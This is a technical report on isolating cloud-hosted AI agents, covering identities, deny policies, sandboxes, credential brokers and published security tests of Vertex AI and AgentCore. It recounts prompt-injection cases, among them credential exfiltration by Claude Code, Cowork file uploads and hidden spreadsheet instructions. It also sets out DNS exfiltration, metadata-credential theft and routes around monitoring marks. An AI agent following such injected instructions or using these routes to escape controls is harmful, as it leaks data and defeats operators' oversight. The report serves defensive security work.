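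AWS now also lets customers run AgentCore agents on ordinary virtual machines in their own accounts. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the machines are in the customer's private network, and the agents still use the execution role. If that role could also manage virtual machines in the account, an agent might be able to alter its own host.

### Google's agent identity

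Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that each agent gets its own identity, which lasts as long as the agent does, and a certificate that Google creates and manages. Google binds the agent's access tokens to this certificate, so when the agent calls a Google service, it has to prove that it holds the certificate as well as the token. If a thief copies only the token and uses it elsewhere, Google rejects the request.

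This closes a gap that IMDSv2 leaves open, since AWS role credentials normally work from anywhere. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends adding a condition that accepts requests only from an approved private network, which can give AWS customers part of the same protection. Neither measure protects against code that uses the credentials from inside the runtime.

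An agent gets an agent identity only if the customer selects that option when creating it. Otherwise, it runs as a service agent, which is a Google-managed account, or as an ordinary service account. A customer-supplied service account is better than a service agent because the customer controls its permissions and can give each agent a separate account. Security testers have found faults in default identities, so a customer who accepts the default should at least check its permissions.

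Agent identity gives each agent two roles by default. They allow access to models and to the agent's own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. A developer can turn off the certificate check with a setting at deployment, for example to let agents share tokens. Google Cloud strongly discourages this because stolen tokens can then be used.

### Microsoft's agent and managed identities

Microsoft uses two layers of identity in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Each Foundry project has a managed identity, which is an account whose credentials Azure manages. An agent identity represents the agent itself and, according to Microsoft, has no credentials of its own. It depends on a "blueprint", a template from which administrators can create many agents of the same type.

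According to Microsoft, when an agent calls a tool, Foundry's Agent Service uses the project's managed identity to authenticate the blueprint to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Entra ID issues a token for that agent. Agent Service exchanges this for a second token that works with one target service, such as Azure Storage, and passes the second token to the tool. The target service then checks which roles the agent identity has.

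The developer never handles a password or key in this process, and the managed identity needs no access to the target service. But the tool receives a working token for that service. If someone compromises the tool, narrow roles on the agent identity limit what the token can do. Microsoft notes that only some tools support agent identities, and that some tool configurations still let developers use the project's managed identity directly.

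All unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so a permission that a developer adds for one experiment is available to all of them. Publishing an agent gives it a separate identity. The shared identity's roles do not carry over, so someone has to grant the necessary ones again, and the operator can then leave out permissions the agent no longer needs.

Blueprints make it easier to manage large numbers of agents. Microsoft explains that an administrator can disable a blueprint to stop all its agents from authenticating. Permissions granted to a blueprint can also pass to every agent created from it, so a mistaken grant can affect them all. Because the blueprint can create new agent identities, the control plane, not an agent, should hold its credentials.

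| | AWS execution role | Google agent identity | Microsoft agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | If the customer creates separate roles | Yes, if the customer selects it | Yes, once the agent is published |
| Source of credentials | Metadata service inside the microVM | Token tied to a certificate on the runtime | Agent Service, through Entra ID |
| A stolen credential used elsewhere | Works until it expires, unless a policy restricts the network | Fails by default | Works only with the service it was issued for |

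### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

A valid credential establishes only who is calling, so the cloud must still check whether that identity is allowed to make the request. AWS (2025) describes rules that deny requests by default. A request succeeds only if some policy allows it and no policy explicitly denies it.

Several policies can apply to the same request:

- **The role's own policy** grants permissions, such as reading objects in a particular bucket.
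- **A permission boundary** sets the most that a role can do. It grants nothing by itself.
- **A session policy** narrows one set of temporary credentials.
- **An organisation-wide policy** limits many accounts at once. AWS has one type for the identities in those accounts and another for their resources.

AWS first looks through all of these for an explicit deny, and one is enough to end the matter. If it finds none, each policy that exists must allow the request. For an ordinary request by a role to a resource in the same account, the rule is

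Allowed = ¬*D* ∧ *O* ∧ *R* ∧ *B* ∧ *S*

where *D* means that any policy explicitly denies the request, and *O*, *R*, *B* and *S* mean that the organisation-wide policies, the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy allow it. If there is no boundary, session policy or organisation-wide policy, that term counts as true.

Policies attached to resources create an exception. A bucket policy can grant a role access that the role's own policy doesn't. If the bucket policy names the role, the boundary still applies. But if it names one session of the role, the request can succeed without permission from the role's policy, the boundary or the session policy. An explicit deny in any of those three still blocks the request.

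Google Cloud has comparable layers. Allow policies grant access and deny policies remove it. A "principal access boundary" limits which resources an identity can reach, regardless of its other permissions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has an agent that summarises sales reports. Its role can read objects in one bucket and call one model. The security team gives all agent roles the same permission boundary, which limits them to reading stored objects and calling models. An organisation-wide policy explicitly denies agent roles permission to change bucket policies, start machines or edit roles.

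When the agent asks to read a report, AWS finds no explicit deny. The organisation-wide policy allows reading, the role's policy allows it for this bucket, and the permissions boundary allows reading in general. The agent has no session policy to restrict it further, so AWS allows the request.

The agent then tries to change the bucket's policy, start a virtual machine and add permissions to its own role. The organisation-wide deny blocks all three. AWS would refuse them even without it, since neither the role's policy nor the boundary allows them.

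The extra layers matter when someone makes a mistake. For example, a developer trying to fix an access error might attach a policy that lets the agent's role do everything.

| Request | Original role policy only | After the mistake, no other limits | After the mistake, with the boundary | After the mistake, with the organisation-wide deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report in the bucket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
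| Change the bucket's policy | Denied | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Start a machine | Denied | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Edit its own role | Denied | Allowed | Denied | Denied |

Either extra layer keeps the agent away from these management actions, but neither fully repairs the mistake. The boundary has to suit every agent in the company, so it allows reading beyond the reports bucket. The agent could now read other teams' files and call more expensive models. Narrow role policies are still necessary to protect data.

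A boundary has no effect if someone forgets to attach it, and an identity with permission to remove boundaries can remove its own. The organisation-wide deny is harder to remove because a central team manages it from outside the agent's account. Even an agent with full administrator permissions in that account cannot lift the deny, unless the account is the one that manages the organisation.

### What to deny across the organisation

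The permissions developers use to deploy agents are a good starting point for a deny list. AWS lists the permissions its toolkit needs, which include creating roles, attaching policies to them, starting software builds and uploading container images, none of which an agent needs to summarise reports.

| Area | Actions to deny to the runtime |
|---|---|
| Roles | Create or edit roles, change who may use them, remove boundaries |
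| Role assignment | Attach a stronger role to a new machine or runtime |
| Machines | Start machines, change metadata settings (which could turn IMDSv1 back on) |
| Agent platform | Create or update runtimes, code interpreters and gateways |
| Remote commands | Open a command shell in other agents' runtimes, where their roles' credentials are available |
| Images and builds | Upload images, start or change builds |
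| Network | Edit routes and firewall rules |
| Storage | Change bucket policies |
| Logs | Delete or redirect logs, change who can read them |

Some agents legitimately switch roles to get credentials for their tools, so the operator should list the roles they may use and deny the rest. Agents that manage infrastructure will need further exceptions, preferably for resources in an account other than their own.

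AWS recommends both boundaries and organisation-wide policies for agents. It lists letting an agent create or modify permission policies as a common mistake, because the agent can use this ability to increase its own privileges.

Operators should check sample policies before copying them. A deny policy in Google Cloud's documentation is described in a comment as preventing all agents in the organisation from creating or deleting buckets. But the permissions it lists are for deleting buckets and creating roles, so an agent with permission to create buckets could still do so. On AWS, a broad deny on changes to log policies would override the sample execution role's permission to make them. Customers should try such a deny on a test agent before applying it everywhere.

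### Conditions that identify agents

A company may want to let an engineer delete a bucket but stop the engineer's coding assistant from doing so. This is difficult when the assistant uses the engineer's credentials, because the requests look the same to AWS.

In March 2026, AWS described two policy conditions that identify requests made through its hosted servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. One of these servers can call more than 15,000 AWS API operations. AWS marks each request that comes through a hosted server and records which server it was. A customer can then write an organisation-wide policy that denies all marked requests, or only certain types, such as deletions. The caller cannot forge or remove the mark, because AWS adds it.

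The mark shows which route a request took, not whether an agent made it. AWS notes that coding assistants can often run shell commands, and a command that calls AWS directly carries no mark. A policy that blocks marked deletions therefore doesn't stop the assistant from deleting the same file from the shell. For that route, AWS tells customers to rely on narrow roles, boundaries and organisation-wide policies. Customers who run their own MCP servers can have the servers tag each session, but must then trust that nobody has modified the servers.

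Customers could once block the hosted servers by denying a set of MCP-specific permissions. AWS now says that those permissions no longer have any effect and that customers must use the new conditions. A company that never updated its old deny policy has therefore lost that protection.

Identifying an agent by its account is more reliable than identifying it by its route. Google's agent identities follow a common naming pattern, so one deny policy can cover every agent in an organisation, whether it uses a tool or runs its own code. On AWS, a company can tag the roles it creates for agents and apply an organisation-wide deny to all roles with that tag. Agents must not be able to change the tag, since removing it would exempt them from the deny. Neither method covers an assistant that uses a person's credentials, which is a good reason to give assistants their own roles.

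### Alerts on unusual use of credentials

Google Cloud can alert customers when an agent tries to fetch a service account's token from the metadata service. It rates this alert as low severity by default and suggests looking for other alerts from around the same time, because the cause may be poor programming practice rather than an attack. The low rating makes sense for software that often contacts the metadata service for legitimate reasons, but a company could reasonably treat the alert as more serious for an agent that should never need to.

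Another approach is to detect when someone uses stolen credentials. A detection rule from the security company Elastic, reproduced in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*, raises an alert when an AgentCore role calls an AWS service it has not called before. AgentCore agents normally use a small set of services for models, logs and metrics, so a first call to the identity or virtual machine service may mean someone has stolen the role's credentials.

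The rule will also flag some agents that follow AWS's recommendations. An agent that requests separate credentials for each tool has to call AWS's temporary credentials service, which is one of the services the rule treats as suspicious. The rule can also miss real thefts, because it identifies AgentCore roles by name. A company that follows the advice to create its own roles, but names them differently, will get no alerts until it changes the rule.

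## Published designs: networks, clusters and credential brokers

Narrow roles and deny rules limit what an agent's own credentials can do, but an agent may come across someone else's. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the colleague's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts.

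The instruction came from the user, so Anthropic's defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect. The company concluded that only controls on the agent's environment would have worked, by blocking the outbound connection and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

### Outbound allow-lists

An outbound allow-list names the destinations a sandbox may contact, and a firewall blocks all others. A sandbox isolated from its host machine still needs this restriction. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that a program with unrestricted internet access does not need to escape its virtual machine to send out anything it can read. The program can also contact the major clouds' management APIs, which have public addresses, and needs only a credential to use them.

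Sandbox products differ in how much network access they allow by default. Docker's sandboxes block web and SSH connections unless a rule allows the destination. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access unless the customer sets a policy. Developers can change that policy while a sandbox is running, so they can download what a job needs and then cut off access before untrusted code starts. *Sandbox network isolation*, written by the AI evaluator METR for its own test platform, describes a strict setting that lets a sandbox reach only the hosts listed in the evaluation.

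Vercel's firewall checks the host name that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection, and blocks connections to unapproved hosts before any data passes. The host name does not identify the requested operation, so this kind of allow-list cannot distinguish reading an S3 object from changing the bucket's policy.

Data can also leave through an approved destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that must reach Anthropic's API. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using a key from that file. The proxy did not block such uploads because it checked only whether the destination was approved.

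Anthropic now thinks of each allow-list entry as permission to use every function at that address. It fixed the fault with a second proxy, which passes requests to the API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. Hostile code that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy.

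AWS customers can make a similar check outside the agent's machine. A private endpoint connects an isolated network to one AWS service without using the public internet, and for many services it can have its own policy. AWS applies the policy to the decrypted request, so it can distinguish operations that look the same to a firewall. For example, an S3 endpoint policy can permit reading objects from one bucket and refuse everything else, including changes to bucket policies. It can also require that the caller and the bucket both belong to the company, so a key from an attacker's own account would not work through the endpoint. But the default policy allows everything, and no endpoint policy applies to requests that reach S3 by another route.

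### Name resolution and package services

A program has to look up a host's address before connecting to it, and the lookup can carry data out. If the name contains stolen text and belongs to a domain the attacker owns, the lookup reaches the attacker's name server. A firewall that blocks connections but permits lookups therefore still lets data out, as security testers found in AWS's AgentCore. Docker sends lookups through an internal resolver that applies the sandbox's network policy. Vercel's strictest mode blocks lookups altogether.

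Agents that write software usually need to install packages, so operators often allow access to a package service. Untrusted code can attack that service, and one such service at OpenAI became a route to the internet. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges. It is also strengthening its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not automatically give wider access.

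### Separate accounts for agents and their management

An allow-list offers no protection if the agent's identity has permission to edit it. A company can reduce this risk by running agents in one cloud account (a project, in Google Cloud) and keeping the tools that manage the agents in another.

On AWS, a permission in one account does not cover resources in a second account unless the second account also grants access. In the earlier example of a developer who accidentally let an agent's role do everything, the role could still act only within the agent's account, so it could not reach the deployment role, log archive and container images in the management account. The management account can hold a role that lets engineers into the agent's account, but the agent's account should have no role that gives access to the management account.

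The agent's role normally belongs to the account it runs in, so an agent with full permissions there could edit that role unless an organisation-wide policy denied it. Network limits are easier to move out of the agent's account, because AWS and Google Cloud both let a central account own a network and share parts of it. An account that only uses the shared part cannot change the network's routes.

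OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends that customers running agents on OpenAI's platform create a dedicated project for each application or workload, and use separate environments for users whose data must not mix.

### The Kubernetes API server and its tokens

Many sandboxes run on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. The cluster's management API runs on the API server, which handles every request to start a pod, read a stored secret or change a network policy. An agent with full access to the API server could start an unrestricted copy of itself.

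Some programs in a cluster, such as a monitoring tool that lists running pods, need to call the API server. To save developers from distributing credentials to these programs, Kubernetes assigns every pod a service account and, by default, places a token for that account in the pod's file system, even if the pod never calls the API server. All pods in a namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) share its default account unless a developer chooses another, so a permission added to that account for one program also applies to the others.

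An operator can withhold the token with a single setting, "automountServiceAccountToken: false". Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that Kubernetes (2026) introduced for workloads such as agent runtimes, can make this compulsory. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* sets out rules that the API server checks before it accepts a new sandbox. Several of them close routes to the control plane or the host:

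| Rule | Route it closes |
|---|---|
| No automatic token | Calling the API server as the pod's service account |
| No token or certificate mounted by hand | Getting a credential through a different setting |
| No use of the host's network | Reaching the metadata service and other services local to the host |
| No access to the host's files | Taking control of the host's container software |
| No privileged containers | Using the host's devices and bypassing most other limits |

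The rules also cover helper containers in the same pod, where someone might otherwise hide a dangerous setting. The project's test suite submits one compliant sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and the API server accepts the first and rejects the rest. These tests confirm that the policy catches unsafe settings, but they don't show that a compliant sandbox withstands an attack. The policy applies to the project's own Sandbox resources, so an operator also has to restrict who can create ordinary pods.

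Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* explains that Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), the company's managed version of Kubernetes, enforces these requirements automatically. On other clusters, operators have to install the policy themselves.

### Role limits

Some agents do need the API server, for example to find out why a pod keeps failing. A Kubernetes role lists the actions an account may take on each type of resource, either in one namespace or across the cluster. An operator can use a role to let such an agent read the pods in one namespace and nothing else.

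Permission to create pods in a Kubernetes namespace normally also lets the creator run them under any service account in that namespace and give them any of its secrets. It is the equivalent of "create a runtime" in the earlier graph. Kubernetes roles can only grant permissions, so an operator cannot use one role to block a permission that another grants by mistake.

### Network policies in a cluster

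A network policy can stop a pod from contacting the API server with a token it found elsewhere, which withholding the pod's own token cannot do. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes a policy that denies all traffic except connections to the sandbox from the program that assigns its work, and connections from the sandbox to the cluster's name service and Anthropic's API. The sandbox is therefore not allowed to connect to the API server or the metadata address. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a post on Google's developer forum, also uses network policies to block the metadata server, in a pipeline that tests AI-written code. According to the trade publication Forkast, Google has built the same separation into its Cloud Run sandboxes.

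Standard network policies cannot match host names, so the entry for Anthropic's API needs an additional control, which varies by platform. Cluster name services usually forward lookups for outside names, so the entry for the name service could let stolen data out unless the operator restricts those lookups.

Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* uses the potentially misleading phrase "default deny" for a default that blocks sandboxed code from reaching unauthorised internal networks and the GKE control plane. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a software vendor's guide, warns that GKE sandboxes can still reach the public internet unless the customer adds a policy. They could therefore contact Google Cloud's other management APIs, so customers should add their own allow-list.

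### Separating the sandbox from the host

Network and token rules depend on code staying inside its container. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let code escape to the host. There it may find the machine's own credentials and other pods' tokens.

Google's *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE* says ordinary container isolation is often insufficient for agents and recommends gVisor, which gives each container its own kernel. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's requests to the operating system. Kata Containers, which Kubernetes lists as an alternative, runs each pod in a small virtual machine. With either one, code has to break through a second layer to reach the host.

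Anthropic uses gVisor for code that runs in its web chat product and a full virtual machine for Cowork. It reports that these standard components have been dependable, but that the allow-list proxy it wrote itself failed.

### Keeping the harness and credentials outside

Keeping valuable credentials out of a sandbox limits what can leak from it. When Anthropic moved its tokens out of the container where generated code runs, it considered narrower tokens too weak a fix. Choosing a safe scope means guessing what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reported that OpenAI added a similar separation to its Agents SDK in April 2026. OpenAI says that running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes but puts the harness within the same boundary as the code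 the model runs.

*How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) distinguishes two layouts. A company can run the harness on its own servers and put only generated code in a sandbox, or it can put the whole agent in a sandbox and hold the credentials elsewhere. Browser Use, which runs millions of web agents, moved from the first layout to the second, partly because updating its servers killed every running agent. Anthropic moved Cowork in the opposite direction because the agent could not respond if its virtual machine failed to start. Either layout can keep credentials away from generated code.

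The service that holds the credentials is a credential broker. Suppose an agent needs to add a comment to a ticket in a company's issue tracker:

1. The agent sends the broker the ticket number, the comment and a token that identifies its session. The issue tracker does not accept this token.
2. The broker checks that the session is active and that it may comment on this ticket.
3. The broker fetches the tracker's credential from a vault and adds it to the request.
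4. The broker calls the tracker.
5. The broker returns the tracker's reply to the agent, without the credential.

Anthropic's proxy for outside tools works much like this, and even the harness never receives the credentials. Browser Use's broker also handles calls to the language model. As Cundric describes it, the broker checks that the session is active. A stricter broker would also check the operation and its values. Browser Use's sandboxes can contact only the broker, so someone who copied a session token could not use it from anywhere else.

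For file transfers, Browser Use's broker gives the sandbox a signed web address that permits the upload or download of a particular file. Such an address resembles the capabilities that Hardy preferred.

A broker can also work as a network proxy. In a design OpenAI describes, tools in the sandbox send requests to an external proxy, which adds credentials for approved destinations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that Vercel's firewall can do the same for Claude agents. Existing tools need few changes, but the proxy has to decrypt their traffic to add the credential, so programs that accept only the original service's certificate will fail.

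Few designs remove every credential. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* says the sandbox has "no ambient credentials", but Google Cloud still supplies tokens limited to the configured storage directories. OpenAI warns that generated code can read the key that connects a sandbox to its service, so it restricts that key to making connections. Anthropic sets up Git, the version control tool, with a repository token so that the agent can use Git without handling the token. In an ordinary Git setup, other programs in the sandbox could read a token stored this way, and Anthropic does not explain how it prevents that.

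### Management in one direction

In these designs, management requests go from the control plane to the runtime. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* describes an API that customers use to create agents, connect data and define network allow-lists. The system applies those settings to the sandbox, which needs no permission to change them. If the sandbox had that permission, hostile code running in it could add a destination to the allow-list or start a copy with weaker limits.

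The rule restricts a sandbox's authority over its infrastructure, but the sandbox can still open connections itself. In Agent Sandbox's design for running Anthropic's agents on a customer's cluster, a small program called a dispatcher checks Anthropic's queue for work, claims a waiting sandbox and assigns it a session. The sandbox then connects to Anthropic to collect its tool calls and return the results. The dispatcher, which runs no untrusted code, has permission to claim sandboxes, while the sandbox has no Kubernetes token. The cluster deletes the sandbox when the session ends.

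According to Agent Sandbox, this limits the damage from a compromised sandbox to one session. But the sandbox holds a key for its whole Anthropic environment, and the dispatcher uses an environment key to collect work for every session. The claim therefore depends on what Anthropic's servers let a sandbox do with its key. Customers can reduce the risk by using separate environments for groups that must stay apart.

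An agent may still need something that only the control plane can provide. In Anthropic's service, if a container fails, the model can retry, and the system then builds a new one from a standard recipe. The model can trigger this management action without writing the new container's settings.

Results also have to return to the harness, and hostile code could get in through a flaw in the software that reads them. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI's stronger sandboxing requirements extend to software that could be compromised while processing model outputs.

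### The broker's own weaknesses

A credential broker can itself be a confused deputy. If it checks only which session sent a request, an injected instruction can use all of that session's permissions. A broker that relays any AWS request gives the agent every permission in the broker's role. An operator can limit this risk by having the broker accept only a short list of specific operations and giving it no management permissions.

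A broker also keeps many credentials in one place. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that stores keys for many AI services. The attackers collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

Hartman, an instructor at the security training company SANS, proposes splitting the broker in two. The first part decides whether to grant a request but has no access to credentials. The second issues short-lived tokens but acts only on signed approvals from the first. An attacker who took over the first part would get no stored credentials but might be able to approve requests. The design also plants fake credentials. Any attempt to use one reveals a compromised agent, and the broker then revokes that agent's real credentials.

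In Hartman's example, an agent reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, opens tickets and posts messages. It receives a 60-second token for the performance data. Hartman argues that someone who hijacks the agent then cannot reach the other three services, because the tokens for them do not exist yet. But the hijacked agent can request those tokens, and the broker approves low-risk requests automatically. Short-lived tokens limit the use of a stolen token, but the broker still needs a policy that distinguishes the attacker's requests from normal work. The proposal is an early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and Hartman reports no tests of it.

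### Two proposals for checking context

Firewalls and roles can check where a request is going and who sent it, but not why the agent made it. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing inappropriate information with an approved one. Medical details, for example, may be appropriate to share with a health app but not with a restaurant booking service.

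One proposed design places a "sidecar", a separate checking program, beside each agent to intercept every tool call, message and outside request. The sidecar gets its policies from a control plane that the agent cannot reach. Fixed rules handle clear cases, such as whether the agent may use a tool at all. In other cases, the decision depends on the data's sensitivity, the user's intent, the task and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar can allow the request, remove some of the data, refuse the request or refer it to a person.

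Tran and colleagues present this as a reference design and do not test it. They acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the sidecar by manipulating the context an agent supplies. The fixed rules do not have this weakness, so management permissions should depend on them rather than on a judgement about intent.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a central decision-maker whose decisions the existing network, identity, device and data controls carry out. It considers the whole chain of people and agents behind a request. If the parties in a chain have permission sets *K*₁ to *K*ₙ, the last agent's effective permissions are

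*K*\* = *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

that is, only the permissions that every party has. Expired permissions do not count.

In the earlier invoice example, the finance agent could make payments but the orchestrator that passed on the request could not, so the intersection excludes payments and the request fails. If the user had also authorised the orchestrator to pay invoices, the fraudulent payment would pass this check. Tallam would still catch it by requiring a person to approve payments, because they are hard to reverse. The design can also restrict an agent based on its earlier actions, for instance by limiting outside messages after it has read confidential data.

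Tallam built and measured only the core of the decision-maker, with simulated agents and controls. The core computed the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the giver lacked. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. In a test of the activity log, a basic chain of records revealed 88.2% of deletions, and periodically signing the latest record raised this to 100%.

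These results support the design's internal logic, but they do not measure how many attacks it would stop in a working system. The full design needs to intervene at seven points in an agent's work. Tallam notes that only one of these points, the moment before a tool call, is available in all current runtimes. Tallam also warns that an attacker who controlled the decision-maker would control every decision.

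### Costs

Separating the harness from the sandbox can make an agent faster. Anthropic's earlier design started a container for every session, even those that never used one. After Anthropic separated the two, the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. A broker adds a network hop to each operation. Cundric gives no measurements but calls this delay "noise" compared with the time a language model takes to respond. Cundric also says that Browser Use now deploys three services instead of one.

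Sandboxes also take time to start. Google Cloud cuts this to less than a second by keeping a pool of them ready, but the customer pays for the idle machines.

Isolation removes functions that some software needs. Programs that must run as the system administrator will not work under Agent Sandbox's policy, and METR's strict setting rejects tasks that require internet access if the evaluation specifies no hosts. Isolation can also hide activity from a company's security tools. Anthropic says that monitoring software on an employee's computer cannot detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring.

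Allow-lists need updating as agents take on new tasks. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a sandbox that prompts an operator to approve or deny each unlisted destination when the agent tries to reach it. The operator doesn't have to predict every destination, but can start approving requests out of habit if they are frequent. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let the agent work freely within fixed limits, prompts fell by 84%.

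## Security tests of commercial agent platforms

Since mid-2025, researchers at several security companies have tested the services that Google and Amazon sell for running agents. They worked in their own cloud accounts and usually wrote the hostile code themselves. Each test therefore shows how far an attacker could get if they already controlled an agent or had some access to the account.

### Google's default agent identity

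Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) describes a test of Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google Cloud's service for hosting agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent with Google's development kit and added a tool that fetched credentials from the metadata service and returned them to the caller. The team then used the credentials to find out what the agent's identity could access.

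The team had not supplied an account for the agent, so it ran as a Google-managed service agent. By default, this account could list and read every file in every storage bucket in the customer's project, whatever the agent's job was.

The credentials also worked outside the customer's project. Google runs each hosted agent in a separate Google-owned project, and Unit 42 could read the storage there, including the agent's packaged code and its container build instructions. It could also download container images from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts cannot open, and list others it had not known about. The build instructions named another internal bucket, but Google's controls blocked the team from opening it.

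Two other weaknesses did not lead to any access. The token's scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used with, covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But the service agent had no permissions in those services by default. Google also stored the agent's code as a pickle, a type of Python file that can run code when a program opens it. Someone who could alter the file might take over the agent, but Unit 42 did not test this.

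Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. The most serious possibility was that an attacker could alter Google's images and so reach other customers. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from doing this.

Google has since changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. The service agent is still the default identity.

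### Two routes for users with few permissions

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had reached the same Google identity two months earlier in *Double Agent*. They tested what someone with few permissions in a company's project, such as an employee or a thief with an employee's password, could do.

The testers began with permission to update an existing agent. They needed no initial storage permissions, because the update process accepted files from a public bucket in any account. They replaced one of the agent's tools with code that gave them control of the agent's machine as soon as anyone used the tool. From that machine they obtained the default service agent's credentials, which gave access to chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files.

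Shparaga and Hasson call this a confused deputy attack. Google checked whether the user had permission to update the agent, but not whether the user was entitled to everything the agent's identity could do. In the earlier graph, permission to update the agent would have an arrow to the service agent.

Their other test involved Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads machine learning jobs across a group of machines. Google's web console let users with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role open a terminal with full administrator rights on the group's main machine. From there, a viewer could get the credentials of another default identity, the Custom Code Service Agent, and use them to read and change stored files and databases. This identity also had permission to issue tokens for other service accounts, which could have exposed much more of the project, but the limited scopes of its own token blocked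 those requests.

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team. Both configurations were still the default when Shparaga and Hasson published their findings in January 2026. They advise customers to restrict the update permission and check who has the viewer role. Google's answer is easier to defend for the agent update, since anyone who can change an agent's code can be expected to control what it does. But few administrators would expect a viewer to have the ability to change data.

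### AgentCore's metadata service

Unit 42 published two reports on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore in April 2026. AgentCore Runtime hosts agents, and a separate tool, Code Interpreter, runs the code they write. Unit 42 ran code in the interpreter and found that AgentCore's metadata service returned credentials in response to a request without the session token that IMDSv2 requires.

Unit 42 acknowledges that this made little difference in the interpreter, because code running there could have obtained a session token anyway. The danger was greater in AgentCore Runtime, where an outsider could have used any SSRF flaw in an agent's web-fetching tool to get the agent's credentials, much as the Capital One intruder did. Unit 42 inferred this risk from how the service replied and did not demonstrate it on a working agent.

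The team reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS began investigating the next day. AWS asked for more details on 14 December and promised changes on 28 January 2026. From 14 February 2026, all newly deployed agents required session tokens.

Agents deployed before then did not change automatically, but AWS added a setting, described in its *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, that lets their owners require tokens. In accounts that already used AgentCore, the interpreter and browser tools accept requests with or without tokens by default. A company with older agents should check this setting on each one.

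### A sandbox that looked up outside names

AWS customers can give a code interpreter one of three levels of network access. Public mode lets it reach the whole internet, and VPC mode connects it to the customer's private network. Sandbox mode is meant for code that needs no network except S3, and AWS originally promised that this mode gave "complete isolation with no external access".

Unit 42 found that sandbox mode blocked connections to outside websites but still allowed DNS lookups, which can carry data out. In a test, Unit 42 hid a word in a lookup and received it at its own name server. An attacker could also send instructions back in the replies.

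The security company BeyondTrust had already reported this to AWS. Its *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a fuller demonstration, in which the researchers controlled an interpreter entirely through DNS queries. They used the interpreter's role to read mock customer records, passwords and financial figures from S3, and sent them out. They used a spreadsheet with hidden instructions to get the model to write the hostile program, a step that most of the other tests skip. BeyondTrust does not report how often a model would follow such instructions.

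AWS changed its mind more than once about how to respond:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the finding to AWS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix. Unit 42 reports the same finding |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
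| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS blocks the channel |

In a statement to BeyondTrust, AWS said its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed name lookups to use S3. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. AWS's *Resource management* now describes sandbox mode as having "limited external network access".

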